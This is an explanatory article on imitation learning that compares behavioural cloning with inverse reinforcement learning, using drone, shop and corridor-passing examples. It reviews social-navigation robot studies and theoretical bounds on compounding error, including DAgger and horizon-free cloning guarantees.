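# Learning a reward function or learning a policy: how imitation generalises to new contexts

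## Copying actions and inferring aims

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator, a person or agent who already has that skill. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to program. For example, few of the people who can drive across a city could write down rules that cover every street.

There are two main ways to learn from the recordings. In behavioural cloning (BC), the machine learns to repeat what the demonstrator did in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and can then work out its own actions. Engineers have had success with both. For BC, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that turned road images into driving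 actions and drove a vehicle across North America. For IRL, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers inferred from an expert's recorded flights how much weight the expert gave to each of 24 features, then used those weights to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

The difference between copying actions and inferring aims matters most when the machine has to act in a situation the demonstrator never faced. A copied action may be wrong there even though the aim behind it still holds. Researchers have debated since the late 1990s whether this is a good general reason to infer aims.

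### States, actions and scores

Both methods use terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a high numerical score. A small example illustrates most of these terms. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) ask students to fly a drone through a storm on a 20-by-20 grid.

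The *state* describes the situation fully enough to predict what can come next. The drone's state is the cell it occupies. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent. The drone can move up, down, left or right, or it can land. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. At the eye of the storm, a drone told to move goes in a random direction instead, while in the far corner of the grid this happens about one time in ten. The storm does not affect landing. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. One can picture the drone's policy as an arrow in every cell.

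A *reward function* scores states or actions. The drone loses one point for each step it spends away from its destination. Because rewards arrive over time, the agent also needs a way to add them up, and the usual one is the *discounted return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a drone that arrives after three steps has a return of $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -2.71$, and one that takes ten steps has a return of about $-6.5$.

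A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Stock control in a small shop is another MDP from the same textbook. The state is the number of units on the shelf (at most two), the action is how many to order, and the dynamics come from random customer demand. The penalty each period is one point per unit ordered, plus the square of the gap between stock and demand. When demand is usually one unit, the best policy is to order one unit if the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise.

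An optimal policy is one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return the agent can get from state $s$. The best action is then

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big),$$

which is the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future prospects. The formula contains the reward $R$, the dynamics $p$ and the discount factor. It contains nothing about where the agent started.

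### One set of recordings, two products

Now take the reward away and leave the learner with only a record of the demonstrator's states and actions.

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded action as the correct answer for the situation in which the demonstrator took it. The engineer chooses a type of function, such as a neural network, and a measure of the gap between the function's output and the demonstrator's action. Training then adjusts the function until the gap is small across the record. The trained function is a policy that can be run directly. Basic cloning needs neither a reward nor a model of the dynamics, but it is prone to compounding error, in which small mistakes lead the policy into unfamiliar states where it makes more mistakes.

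IRL takes the same record and searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator's choices come out as good ones. Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measured properties of a state or action such as travel time:

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a).$$

The learner then has only $k$ weights to find. To turn the resulting reward function into behaviour, it must solve the MDP that the reward completes, either by planning with a model of the dynamics or by reinforcement learning. Reward-based imitation combines both steps, inferring the reward and then optimising it.

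Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns to cross a city as quickly as possible from an expert's example routes. A cloning learner might learn that the expert turns right at a particular intersection, which may not help it at intersections the expert never visited. A learner that infers a reward looks for what the expert's routes have in common, perhaps a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs. It can then plan routes with the same advantages through streets that aren't in the examples.

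This is an illustration, not an experiment, and the comparison is somewhat lopsided. The reward learner gets speed limits and stop signs as features, and it needs a road map to plan on. The cloning learner seems to get little more than the identity of the intersection. If it also received the speed limits of the roads ahead, it could learn to take the faster one at an intersection it had never seen. It would still struggle where the fast road leads into a long detour, because noticing the detour requires looking several streets ahead, as the planner does. So some of the reward learner's advantage in the example comes from the features and the map.

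Some policies take richer inputs. Osa and colleagues describe a knot-tying robot that learned from demonstrations in varied situations to map the task situation directly to a whole trajectory. Gammelli and colleagues discuss policies that take the desired goal as an input, and expect them to generalise better to unseen goals than policies that don't.

### The case for the reward

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in an abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Arora and Doshi report the argument that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function stays intact, and if the new environment contains extra states,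 the learner may only need to extend the function to cover them.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) made the point more strongly in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

One of these three claims can hold where another fails. Whether the reward is more succinct than the policy clearly varies with the task. For the drone, the reward is a single sentence and the policy is 400 arrows. For the shop, the policy is one short rule, while the reward is a cost formula that yields no decision until someone adds the probabilities of demand. Osa and colleagues base the choice between BC and IRL on which gives the most compact description of the behaviour. They expect this to be the reward when the behaviour involves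 deliberation and long-term planning, and say that a direct mapping is often more compact elsewhere.

Robustness and transferability are harder to judge from examples, and researchers now claim them more cautiously. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the idea that rewards are succinct and transferable as a "presupposition" of learning by IRL. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this idea as the motivation for the field, but says it is unclear whether an inferred reward will produce the right behaviour under new dynamics, because many different reward functions explain the same demonstrations (reward ambiguity). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics it was trained under, with a reward, which can transfer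 "in principle". The classical claim is best read as a hypothesis about the demonstrator's true reward, which leaves open whether a learner can recover enough of it.

### Four ways the context can change

"A new context" can mean several different situations. Researchers often formalise it with a contextual MDP, in which some circumstances are set at the start of an episode and stay fixed until it ends. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists the starting states, the dynamics, the reward, and what the agent observes as things that such a context can alter. For imitation, it helps to distinguish changes that alter the correct action in a given state from changes that only take the learner to states it has not seen.

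| Change of context | What differs in the MDP | Correct action in a given state |
|---|---|---|
| New starting state | Only where the episode begins | Stays the same |
| New goal or layout | The reward (goal), or which moves are possible (layout) | Often changes |
| New dynamics | The probabilities of the next state | Can change |
| New behaviour by others | The next state, through other agents' choices | Can change |

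*Explore-Go* (2024) studies tasks that differ only in their starting states. An optimal policy is optimal from every state, so a drone that takes off from a different corner should follow the same policy as before. (If fuel is limited, the state has to include how much is left, because otherwise the best action may depend on how long the drone has been flying.) A cloned policy may well fail from the new corner, but only because its demonstrations did not cover that region. The actions it copied correctly are still correct, and demonstrations from the new region would help.

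**New goals or layouts.** If the drone's destination moves from the right edge of the grid to the left, many of the arrows have to reverse. A learned reward that values one particular cell on the right is as out of date as the old policy. It stays valid only if its features describe the goal in general terms, such as distance to the current destination. A learned reward is more likely to stay valid when the layout changes, because the same features can apply to a new arrangement of objects. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose designers used expert demonstrations to recover the cost of a footstep as a function of terrain features. The robot's footstep planning could then generalise to different terrain. They add that a similar reward for tying knots would be hard to learn, since complex manipulation often needs a nonlinear reward.

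New dynamics are the case closest to Russell's argument. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), physical properties such as gravity and friction vary while the reward stays fixed. The shop example shows how copying can go wrong when customers stop coming. The copied rule still orders a unit for the empty shelf, which costs two points in the first period and one point in every later period while the unit sits unsold. The right policy is now to order nothing, which costs nothing. A learner with the cost formula can work this out, provided it also knows that demand has gone.

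A learned reward helps in a new context only if the learner optimises it again, using either a model of the new dynamics or fresh trial and error. Reusing the policy from the old context loses much of the benefit, and *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) notes that policies from deep reinforcement learning tend to overfit to their training contexts. Re-optimising is not always enough, either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the demonstrator, reward ambiguity rules out any general guarantee of transfer to different dynamics.

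A new context can also involve a different body. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the expert's best policy may not be the best one for a robot with different dynamics or capabilities.

**New behaviour by others.** Arora and Doshi describe a car that has to merge onto a congested freeway, either ahead of or behind a car already in the lane. Whether the merging driver should speed up or hold back depends on what the other driver does. For the merging driver, the other car is part of the dynamics. If the state includes its position and speed, and its driver behaves like the drivers in the recordings, the dynamics are essentially unchanged. But in a city where drivers rarely give way, the same gap at the same speed may call for a different action, even if the merging driver cares about safety and speed as before. To use an inferred reward there, the learner has to predict what the other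 driver will do. This is harder than predicting wind or friction, because the other driver is also watching the merging car and may react to it.

All four cases assume that the learner can observe what has changed. If the context is part of the learner's input, a new context is an unfamiliar input, and a policy can in principle learn to respond to it. If the context is hidden, both methods can fail. Osa and colleagues describe a demonstrator who steers round an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it when there is no obstacle. Inferring a reward from the same recordings would not obviously help, because the obstacle is not among the learner's features and the learner could easily conclude that the demonstrator preferred the longer path.

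## A worked example: walkers who pass on the right

Two people walk towards each other in a corridor. In many countries each moves slightly to the right, and they pass without trouble. A machine that watched enough of these encounters could learn the rule "step right". It could also learn what the walkers are trying to avoid, and use that to decide what to do when a bench blocks the right-hand side.

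To keep the comparison simple, suppose the other walker keeps to their line at a steady pace whatever the learner does. This makes them part of the dynamics, like the storm around the drone. Real pedestrians react to each other, which helps explain why a group settles on the right and not the left, but we can do the arithmetic without it.

### Four encounters

Suppose the demonstrator tries to keep this cost low:

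$$\text{cost} = n_{\text{extra}} + 100\,n_{\text{collision}} + w\,n_{\text{right}}$$

The first term counts the steps beyond those needed to walk straight ahead, the second counts collisions, and the third counts the steps during which an oncoming walker is close by on the demonstrator's right. The reward is the negative of this sum, without discounting. The weight $w$ measures how strongly the demonstrator prefers to pass on the right. Moving to the left puts the oncoming walker on the demonstrator's right and adds a penalty of $w$ for each of the two steps it takes to pass, which moving to the right avoids. In this example, $w = 2$.

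In an open corridor, the other walker comes straight at the demonstrator. Going straight ahead or standing still ends in a collision. Moving over one lane and back takes 2 extra steps on either side. The total penalty is 2 for passing on the right and $2 + 2w = 6$ for passing on the left, so the demonstrator goes right.

Suppose a bench now stands on the right, so the right-hand detour takes 10 extra steps. Passing on the left still costs 6, so the demonstrator goes left.

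Sometimes the other walker is already well to the right, say by two lanes. Going straight takes no extra steps but leaves the other walker on the right for two steps, which incurs a penalty of $2w = 4$. To pass on the usual side, the demonstrator would have to cross three lanes and come back, which incurs a penalty of 6, so going straight is better.

Two walkers can't pass each other in a passage one person wide. If the other walker is already inside, going in means a collision. Waiting to the right of the entrance until they come out adds 4 steps.

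| Encounter | Main options | Best action when $w = 2$ | Cost of "step right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | Right 2, left $2 + 2w$ | Right (2) | 2 |
| Bench on the right | Right 10, left $2 + 2w$ | Left (6) | 10 |
| Other walker already to the right | Straight $2w$, cross over 6 | Straight (4) | 6 |
| Passage one person wide | Wait 4, go in 100 | Wait (4) | 100 |

A machine that has copied "step right" from the open corridor does well only there. At the bench it takes a long detour. When the other walker is already to the right, crossing over completely wastes effort. So does copying only the one-lane sidestep, which takes two extra steps and still leaves the other walker on the machine's right for two steps. In the passage the machine has no room to step right, and it collides if it goes in anyway.

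These failures have different causes. The walker who is already to the right only changes the starting state, while the bench and the passage change the layout.

One formula with three terms gives the best action in all four encounters, as long as the learner can also plan around the bench and the other walker.

### Inferring the penalty

So far $w$ has been known. Suppose instead that the learner knows the penalties for a step and for a collision, but has to infer $w$ from a demonstrator who always takes the option with the lowest penalty.

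In the open corridor, the demonstrator goes right, so $2 < 2 + 2w$, which shows only that $w$ is positive. A learner that has seen nothing else might settle on $w = 5$. At the bench, it would walk the 10 extra steps because it would put the cost of going left at 12. With the other walker already to the right, it would cross over at a cost of 6 to avoid a cost of 10. The copied rule makes the same mistakes without the extra work of inferring a reward. The learner would still wait at the narrow passage, but only because it was told the cost of a collision.

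More varied demonstrations help. A demonstrator who goes left at the bench shows that $2 + 2w < 10$, so $w$ is below 4. One who goes straight past the walker on the right shows that $2w < 6$, so $w$ is below 3. The narrow passage doesn't constrain $w$, because $w$ affects neither option. Any value between 0 and 3 now gives the right action in all four encounters.

The learned reward may still give the wrong answer in a fifth case. Suppose a litter bin makes the right-hand detour 4 steps long. The demonstrator, with $w = 2$, still goes right, because going left costs 6. A learner that had settled on $w = 0.5$ would go left, because it would estimate that cost as 3. In general, if the right-hand detour takes $d$ steps, the demonstrator goes right when $d < 2 + 2w$. Each demonstration with a new $d$ therefore shows whether $w$ is above or below $(d-2)/2$. The reward generalises only as far as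 the demonstrations determine $w$, and some demonstrations narrow its range much more than others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then asks for demonstrations in those that would reduce its uncertainty most.

A clone could also learn when to go left, go straight or wait, if its input included the bench, the walls and the other walker's position and it had enough examples of each encounter. The reward learner needs fewer examples. It can handle the narrow passage without having seen one, and a demonstration at the bench gives it some information about how to handle the walker on the right, though not enough, since $w = 3.5$ fits the bench demonstration but fails with the walker.

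As with the city routes, some of this advantage comes from the inputs. A clone that received the length of the right-hand detour would only need to learn one threshold, at 6 steps, which is as simple as learning $w$. A reward learner with different features might infer that the demonstrator likes to be near the right-hand wall, which explains the behaviour in the open corridor equally well.

### A robot with a hand-written penalty

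Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot with a reward much like the one above. Their simulated agents could see the position, velocity and size of the agents nearby, but not their goals or preferred speeds. The basic reward encouraged an agent to reach its goal quickly without colliding. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for being in certain positions relative to the nearest agent:

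$$R = R_{\text{col}} + q_n\, I(\text{the agents' positions fall in a penalty region})$$

Here $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the penalty $q_n$ corresponds to $w$. For passing, the region covers an oncoming agent between 1 and 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right. An agent counts as oncoming if its heading differs by more than 135 degrees. A similar region discourages overtaking on the right by applying a penalty when a slower agent is just ahead on the left, and another covers crossing paths. The passing and crossing penalties do not apply within 3 metres of the goal.

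The idea was that people find it hard to describe exactly when and how far to turn for someone, but easy to say what counts as a violation. That description can be rough, because when two agents meet head-on, passing on the left is as fast as passing on the right, and even a crude penalty breaks the tie.

The results support this. Training converged within 700 episodes, meaning that the agents passed on the right in every validation case. With regions 30% smaller, convergence took 1,250 episodes, and larger regions could make training unstable. If training converged, region size had little effect on the final behaviour, because well-behaved agents stay out of the regions.

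Chen and colleagues also mirrored the regions and trained a second policy from the same starting point, which learned the left-hand rules. On 200 random test cases with two agents, each policy favoured its own side by 98 to 2 when passing, and by roughly 85 to 15 when crossing or overtaking. With four agents the preference was weaker, and the right-handed policy kept to its rule in 88% of passing encounters and about 70% of the others.

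Agents trained without any such penalty also developed conventions. In the two-agent tests they favoured the right by 90 to 10 when passing, but they also tended to overtake on the right, which mixes the two sets of human rules. (Similarly, the four-legged robots in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) came to yield to the right, although their training objective did not specify this.) The penalty was needed only to select a particular convention, since without it the agents' habits depended largely on how the network was initialised and which training cases it happened to get.

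One of their simulations, which used an earlier policy with no norm penalty, resembles the encounter with a walker who is already to the right. Two agents meeting head-on passed on the right, and still did so when the researchers shifted their starting positions slightly sideways. With a larger shift they changed sides, because that made their paths shorter and smoother. Chen and colleagues say the agents with the penalty don't always follow their rule because of the same trade-off between keeping to a side and taking a shorter, smoother path, which engineers can adjust through $q_n$. Following the rule increased the agents' average delay on the way to their goals by about 20%.

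The researchers then put the right-handed policy on a wheeled robot and sent it to ten random goals in a university building, on average more than 50 metres apart. The robot travelled at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. Each minute, about ten people came within 2 metres of it, and these were students on their way to lectures and visiting tourists, not recruits. A safety driver walked behind and never had to intervene. This is good evidence that the robot could move safely among people. The evidence on manners is weaker, because the paper says that the robot "generally respected social norms" but gives no count. The trial also did not test the bench case, because the network's input describes only other agents, and a separate planner dealt with walls and furniture.

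The experiment shows that a short reward can produce suitable behaviour in many situations that nobody demonstrated, but Chen and colleagues wrote the reward by hand, so it does not show that a machine can find such a reward by watching people. They doubted that imitation would work well here. The usual method matches the averages of certain features, such as how close people come to each other. These features vary from person to person, and even between two runs by the same person, so they questioned whether the results would carry over to new environments. They compared their agents with their own earlier policy and with optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a standard geometric rule for choosing a safe velocity, but not with an imitation method, so they did not test this doubt.

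### Learning the preference from pedestrians

Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried the approach that Chen's group doubted. They assumed that people don't always take the cheapest path but are exponentially more likely to take a cheaper one:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big(-\theta^\top f(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the joint path of everyone in the encounter, $f(x)$ lists its features and $\theta$ holds the weights. The features of the path itself are travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to other people and to obstacles. Training adjusts the weights until paths drawn from the model have the same average features as the recorded ones.

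Under this assumption, the demonstrator in the example above is $e^{2w}$ times as likely to go right as left in the open corridor, or about 55 times as likely when $w = 2$. A learner that sees someone go left in 2 encounters out of 100 can estimate $w$ at about 1.9, and 5 out of 100 would suggest about 1.5. The occasional lapses let the learner estimate a weight that perfect behaviour would leave undetermined, provided that lapses become rarer as the reward lost grows, in the way the formula assumes.

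Kretzschmar and colleagues modelled the choice of side as a separate decision with its own learned weights. One feature records whether two people pass on the left or the right, which lets the model learn a local preference. Another counts how often someone walks through the middle of a group. A third is the cost of the best available path on that side, so an obstacle on the right can outweigh a preference for that side if it raises the cost enough, as the bench does.

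They trained the model on two sets of recordings. In one, four people walked between numbered positions for an hour and were given newspaper articles to memorise so that they would not think about their walking. The other covers 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. On encounters held back from training, the model predicted people's paths more accurately than three alternatives, including ORCA's predecessor and a model that treats pedestrians as particles under social forces. The researchers also asked ten people to judge whether animated paths came from humans. The judges thought 79% of the real paths were human, compared with 68% of the learned model's and 35% of the social-force model's.

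A robotic wheelchair running the model came closer to the bench example than anything in Chen's study. It met an unmapped obstacle in a corridor and planned to pass it on the right. When a pedestrian approached from the opposite end, the wheelchair predicted they would take the other side and kept to its plan. In another run, the pedestrian insisted on taking the wheelchair's side. The wheelchair revised its prediction, gave way and passed on the left, whereas a copied rule of "keep right" would have led to a standoff.

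These results answer part of Chen's objection. The learned weights carried over to encounters outside the training data, even though the walkers' behaviour varied. But the held-out encounters came from the same two places as the training data, and the wheelchair runs are single illustrations. The researchers compared their model with a conventional planner that assumed pedestrians would keep a constant velocity, but not with a behavioural clone. When required to keep 0.8 metres away from people, the planner could find no path 60% of the time, while the learned model never got stuck. Much of that difference probably comes from predicting that people will make room, and a good clone might also learn to exploit that behaviour.

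Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the narrow passage more recently in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded 15 demonstrations of a simulated robot meeting a person at a doorway and used them to train a neural network to assign a reward to every spot near the door, given a view from above and the recent paths of the robot and the person. The robot planned its path on this map of rewards, which it updated five times a second. It learned to leave room, wait for the person and then go through, and it succeeded about 92% of the time in 13 new arrangements of starting points and goals. With ORCA and a shortest-path planner, the robot got stuck in ten of the 13. A hand-written rule to back off to the starting point worked about 82% of the time and took about 30 seconds longer.

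So a robot can learn to wait from a few demonstrations. But the doorway was the same throughout, and the researchers helped by adding extra paths from nearby starting points and marking where the demonstrator had paused. The plain version of the method reached only about 82%, because the robot tended to get stuck in places the demonstrations had not covered. The reward is also now the output of a large network rather than a short formula, and that network has to generalise to new scenes just as a cloned policy does.

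### What engineers do now

Engineers have long written social norms as weighted terms in a cost function, and *SoGuDiff* (2026) notes that an engineer can set the weights or IRL can learn them. Learning them takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve the planning problem again each time it adjusts the reward. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) lists this as a drawback of IRL but also says that learned rewards can capture complex behaviour.

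Many recent systems use hand-written rewards. *SRL-ORCA* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2023) follows Chen's approach and adds small rewards for passing on the right, overtaking on the left and giving way to priority vehicles. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses a longer list of rewards, with weights of 0.15 for keeping a comfortable distance, 0.1 for yielding and 0.005 for facing the right way. The researchers chose these weights to keep the terms at similar magnitudes. That is a sensible way to make training work, but it makes the weights weak evidence of how much people mind a robot that comes too close.

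Hand-written reward terms are easy to change. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) began with a policy that imitated successful runs by other simulated agents and followed neither a keep-left nor a keep-right rule. They then added a penalty of 0.25 for being on the wrong side of pedestrians, the same as for a collision, and trained the policy further. The robot learned to follow whichever rule they chose, with little loss in its ability to reach the goal. A policy trained only by imitation would have needed new demonstrations for each rule.

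The agents that the cloned policy imitated didn't follow this rule, so the policy couldn't have learned it from them. The comparison is therefore unfair to cloning. The further training also relied heavily on cloning, because the cloned policy stayed fixed and a second network learned only to select among the manoeuvres that policy could already produce.

Pang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *RANGER*, combined the two methods similarly but wanted manoeuvres that the copied policy rarely produces. They trained a policy on 94 kilometres of simulated demonstrations, about a tenth of them by human operators and the rest by navigation algorithms. They then used separate rewards for avoiding collisions, yielding, merging into a flow of people and passing groups. They think imitation mainly reproduces what the demonstrators did and offers limited ability to learn anything further.

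*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this view. The researchers turned 33.8 hours of first-person walking videos into a simulator. As in the worked example, the recorded pedestrians follow their original paths whatever the robot does. The researchers trained the robot with a simple reward for reaching the goal quickly and smoothly without collisions, rather than training it to copy the person holding the camera. The reward had no term for the passing side. The robot succeeded in 92.6% of episodes from cities not in the training data, 81.2% of episodes in a separate simulator (the best rival managed 75.0%), and 19 of 20 real-world trials. When training started with imitation of the camera holder, the final results were slightly worse.

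This is a stronger test of new layouts than the others, but success means arriving without a collision, so a robot could score well and still pass everyone on the wrong side. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) reviewed over 100 studies that use deep reinforcement learning and found no standard measures of social behaviour. Without such measures, it is hard to tell whether robots behave better with learned or hand-written rewards.

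The passing side may not be the right thing to reward. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway past a robot. The convention was clear, with 69% of encounters ending on the same side. But the robots that followed it most often, in 81% and 76% of encounters, got the lowest ratings. They did not signal a side and left the choice to the person. A robot that picked a side at random but signalled it early followed the convention only 51% of the time, yet people settled on a side about a second sooner. Participants gave the best ratings to robots that signalled a side and adapted it to the person's movements.

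If that result holds more widely, a learner whose only feature is the passing side could infer $w$ accurately and still miss much of what people care about. An engineer who writes the penalty by hand could make the same mistake.

People may not agree on $w$ either. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) surveyed people online about a small self-driving cart, asking some to answer as passengers and others as pedestrians. When the cart met or overtook a single pedestrian, the passengers thought it much safer for the cart to pass on the right than to wait, while the pedestrians showed no clear preference. When everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, the pedestrians wanted the cart on the left. A single weight learned from both groups might suit neither group.

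## How a policy is copied, and where the copy fails

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to a large set of recorded pairs, each containing a state the demonstrator was in and the action they took there. For example, the state might be a corridor with someone walking towards the demonstrator, and the action a step to the right. The measure of fit depends on the kind of action.

If the possible actions form a short list, the policy gives a probability to each one, and training minimises the *log loss*:

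$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

Here $i$ counts the demonstrations and $t$ the steps within each one. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 for that step, and one that gives it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Minimising the loss gives the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely.

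For continuous actions such as steering angles, engineers often use the squared error instead, which is the average of $\lVert a - \pi(s)\rVert^2$ over the table. A well-known problem is that minimising this error averages distinct strategies. If half the demonstrators pass a pillar a metre to its left and the other half pass a metre to its right, the single answer with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which leads into the pillar. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates this problem from the other ways cloning fails. A policy that outputs a full probability distribution can avoid this averaging by keeping both options.

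Training does not run the policy or evaluate outcomes, so it needs no simulator or reward. The clone does no planning at run time, because the demonstrator has already done it and the table contains the results. But the table contains very little about what to do after the kinds of mistakes the clone will make.

### Small errors over a long task

A clone's errors compound because its actions determine which states it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the clone's error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits, and $J$ the expected total cost. Then

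$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $T = 100$ and an error rate of 1%, the bound on the added cost is $T^2\varepsilon = 100$. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the added cost would be about $T\varepsilon = 1$. The bound grows with the square of the horizon $T$ because a longer task gives the clone more chances to err and leaves more steps for each error to affect.

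A hundred-step task can produce an added cost of at most 100, so the bound rules nothing out in this example. The growth it describes does occur, though. On a cliff path, for example, the first wrong step ends the walk, and every step from then on counts as lost. A clone with a 1% error rate loses about half a step on average in a ten-step walk and about 37 steps in a hundred-step walk, which is about seventy times the loss for ten times the length.

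*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports the problem in two video games. In the first, a person steered a kart round a track floating in space. The clone kept falling off, and recording more laps did not help, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed a recovery. In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of how to get away from them.

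Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Run the clone and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the table, train a new clone on all of it, and return to step 2.

The engineer then keeps whichever clone does best in validation. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. Mario learned to get unstuck and covered roughly 3,000 units of stages about 4,250 units long.

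DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant that doesn't depend on $T$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ now refers to states that the clones themselves reach. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In a corridor, a walker who drifts towards the wall can get back on course in a couple of steps, so $u$ is about 2, and the main term for a hundred-step walk is also about 2. On the cliff path, $u$ is close to 100, so the guarantee is no better than plain cloning's.

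So drift can be corrected without a reward. The correction mainly requires the demonstrator's time, but sometimes the demonstrator can't help. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained clone gets into.

### A better guarantee for plain cloning

For more than a decade, theorists expected cloning to do badly on long tasks because of the quadratic bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the apparent disadvantage came from how earlier researchers had analysed cloning.

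They compare whole runs instead of single steps. Let the clone and a demonstrator who never acts at random start in the same state. Until they first disagree they pass through the same states, so the chance that they disagree at some point in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. The clone's shortfall is then at most this chance multiplied by $R$, the largest total reward the task can give. Log loss suits this comparison because the log losses of the steps add up to a measure of how well the policy explains the entire run. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the shortfall in reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

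$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the task does not appear in the bound. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there are a million candidate policies and $\delta = 5\%$, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, rather than $T^2$ as in the older analysis.

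This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. At a 1% rate, if errors are independent, 63% of hundred-step runs contain at least one error. Foster and colleagues instead analyse how the number of runs with any error falls as demonstrations are added, and find that it falls much faster than the earlier analysis implied. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no method that queries the demonstrator can improve on this in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's normalised shortfall did not grow as the task got longer.

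The result requires that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, that the clone use the same function (or at least shared parameters) at every step, and that the environment stay the same. Foster and colleagues say that DAgger may still help when these conditions fail, and later papers have shown how much the result depends on them. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies learners whose candidate policies cannot reproduce the demonstrator exactly, and gives a lower bound on their error that grows with the square root of the sequence length.

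Demonstrators also slip. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that the demonstrator acts at random in a fraction $\eta$ of steps, while the learner wants to do as well as the demonstrator would without the slips. Learning from recordings alone can then require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. One can see why from a small calculation: with slips in 5% of steps, only about one hundred-step recording in 170 is free of them. If the learner can ask the same unreliable demonstrator about states it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially. (In the corridor example, occasional lapses helped the learner to estimate the penalty $w$. A plain clone simply copies them.)

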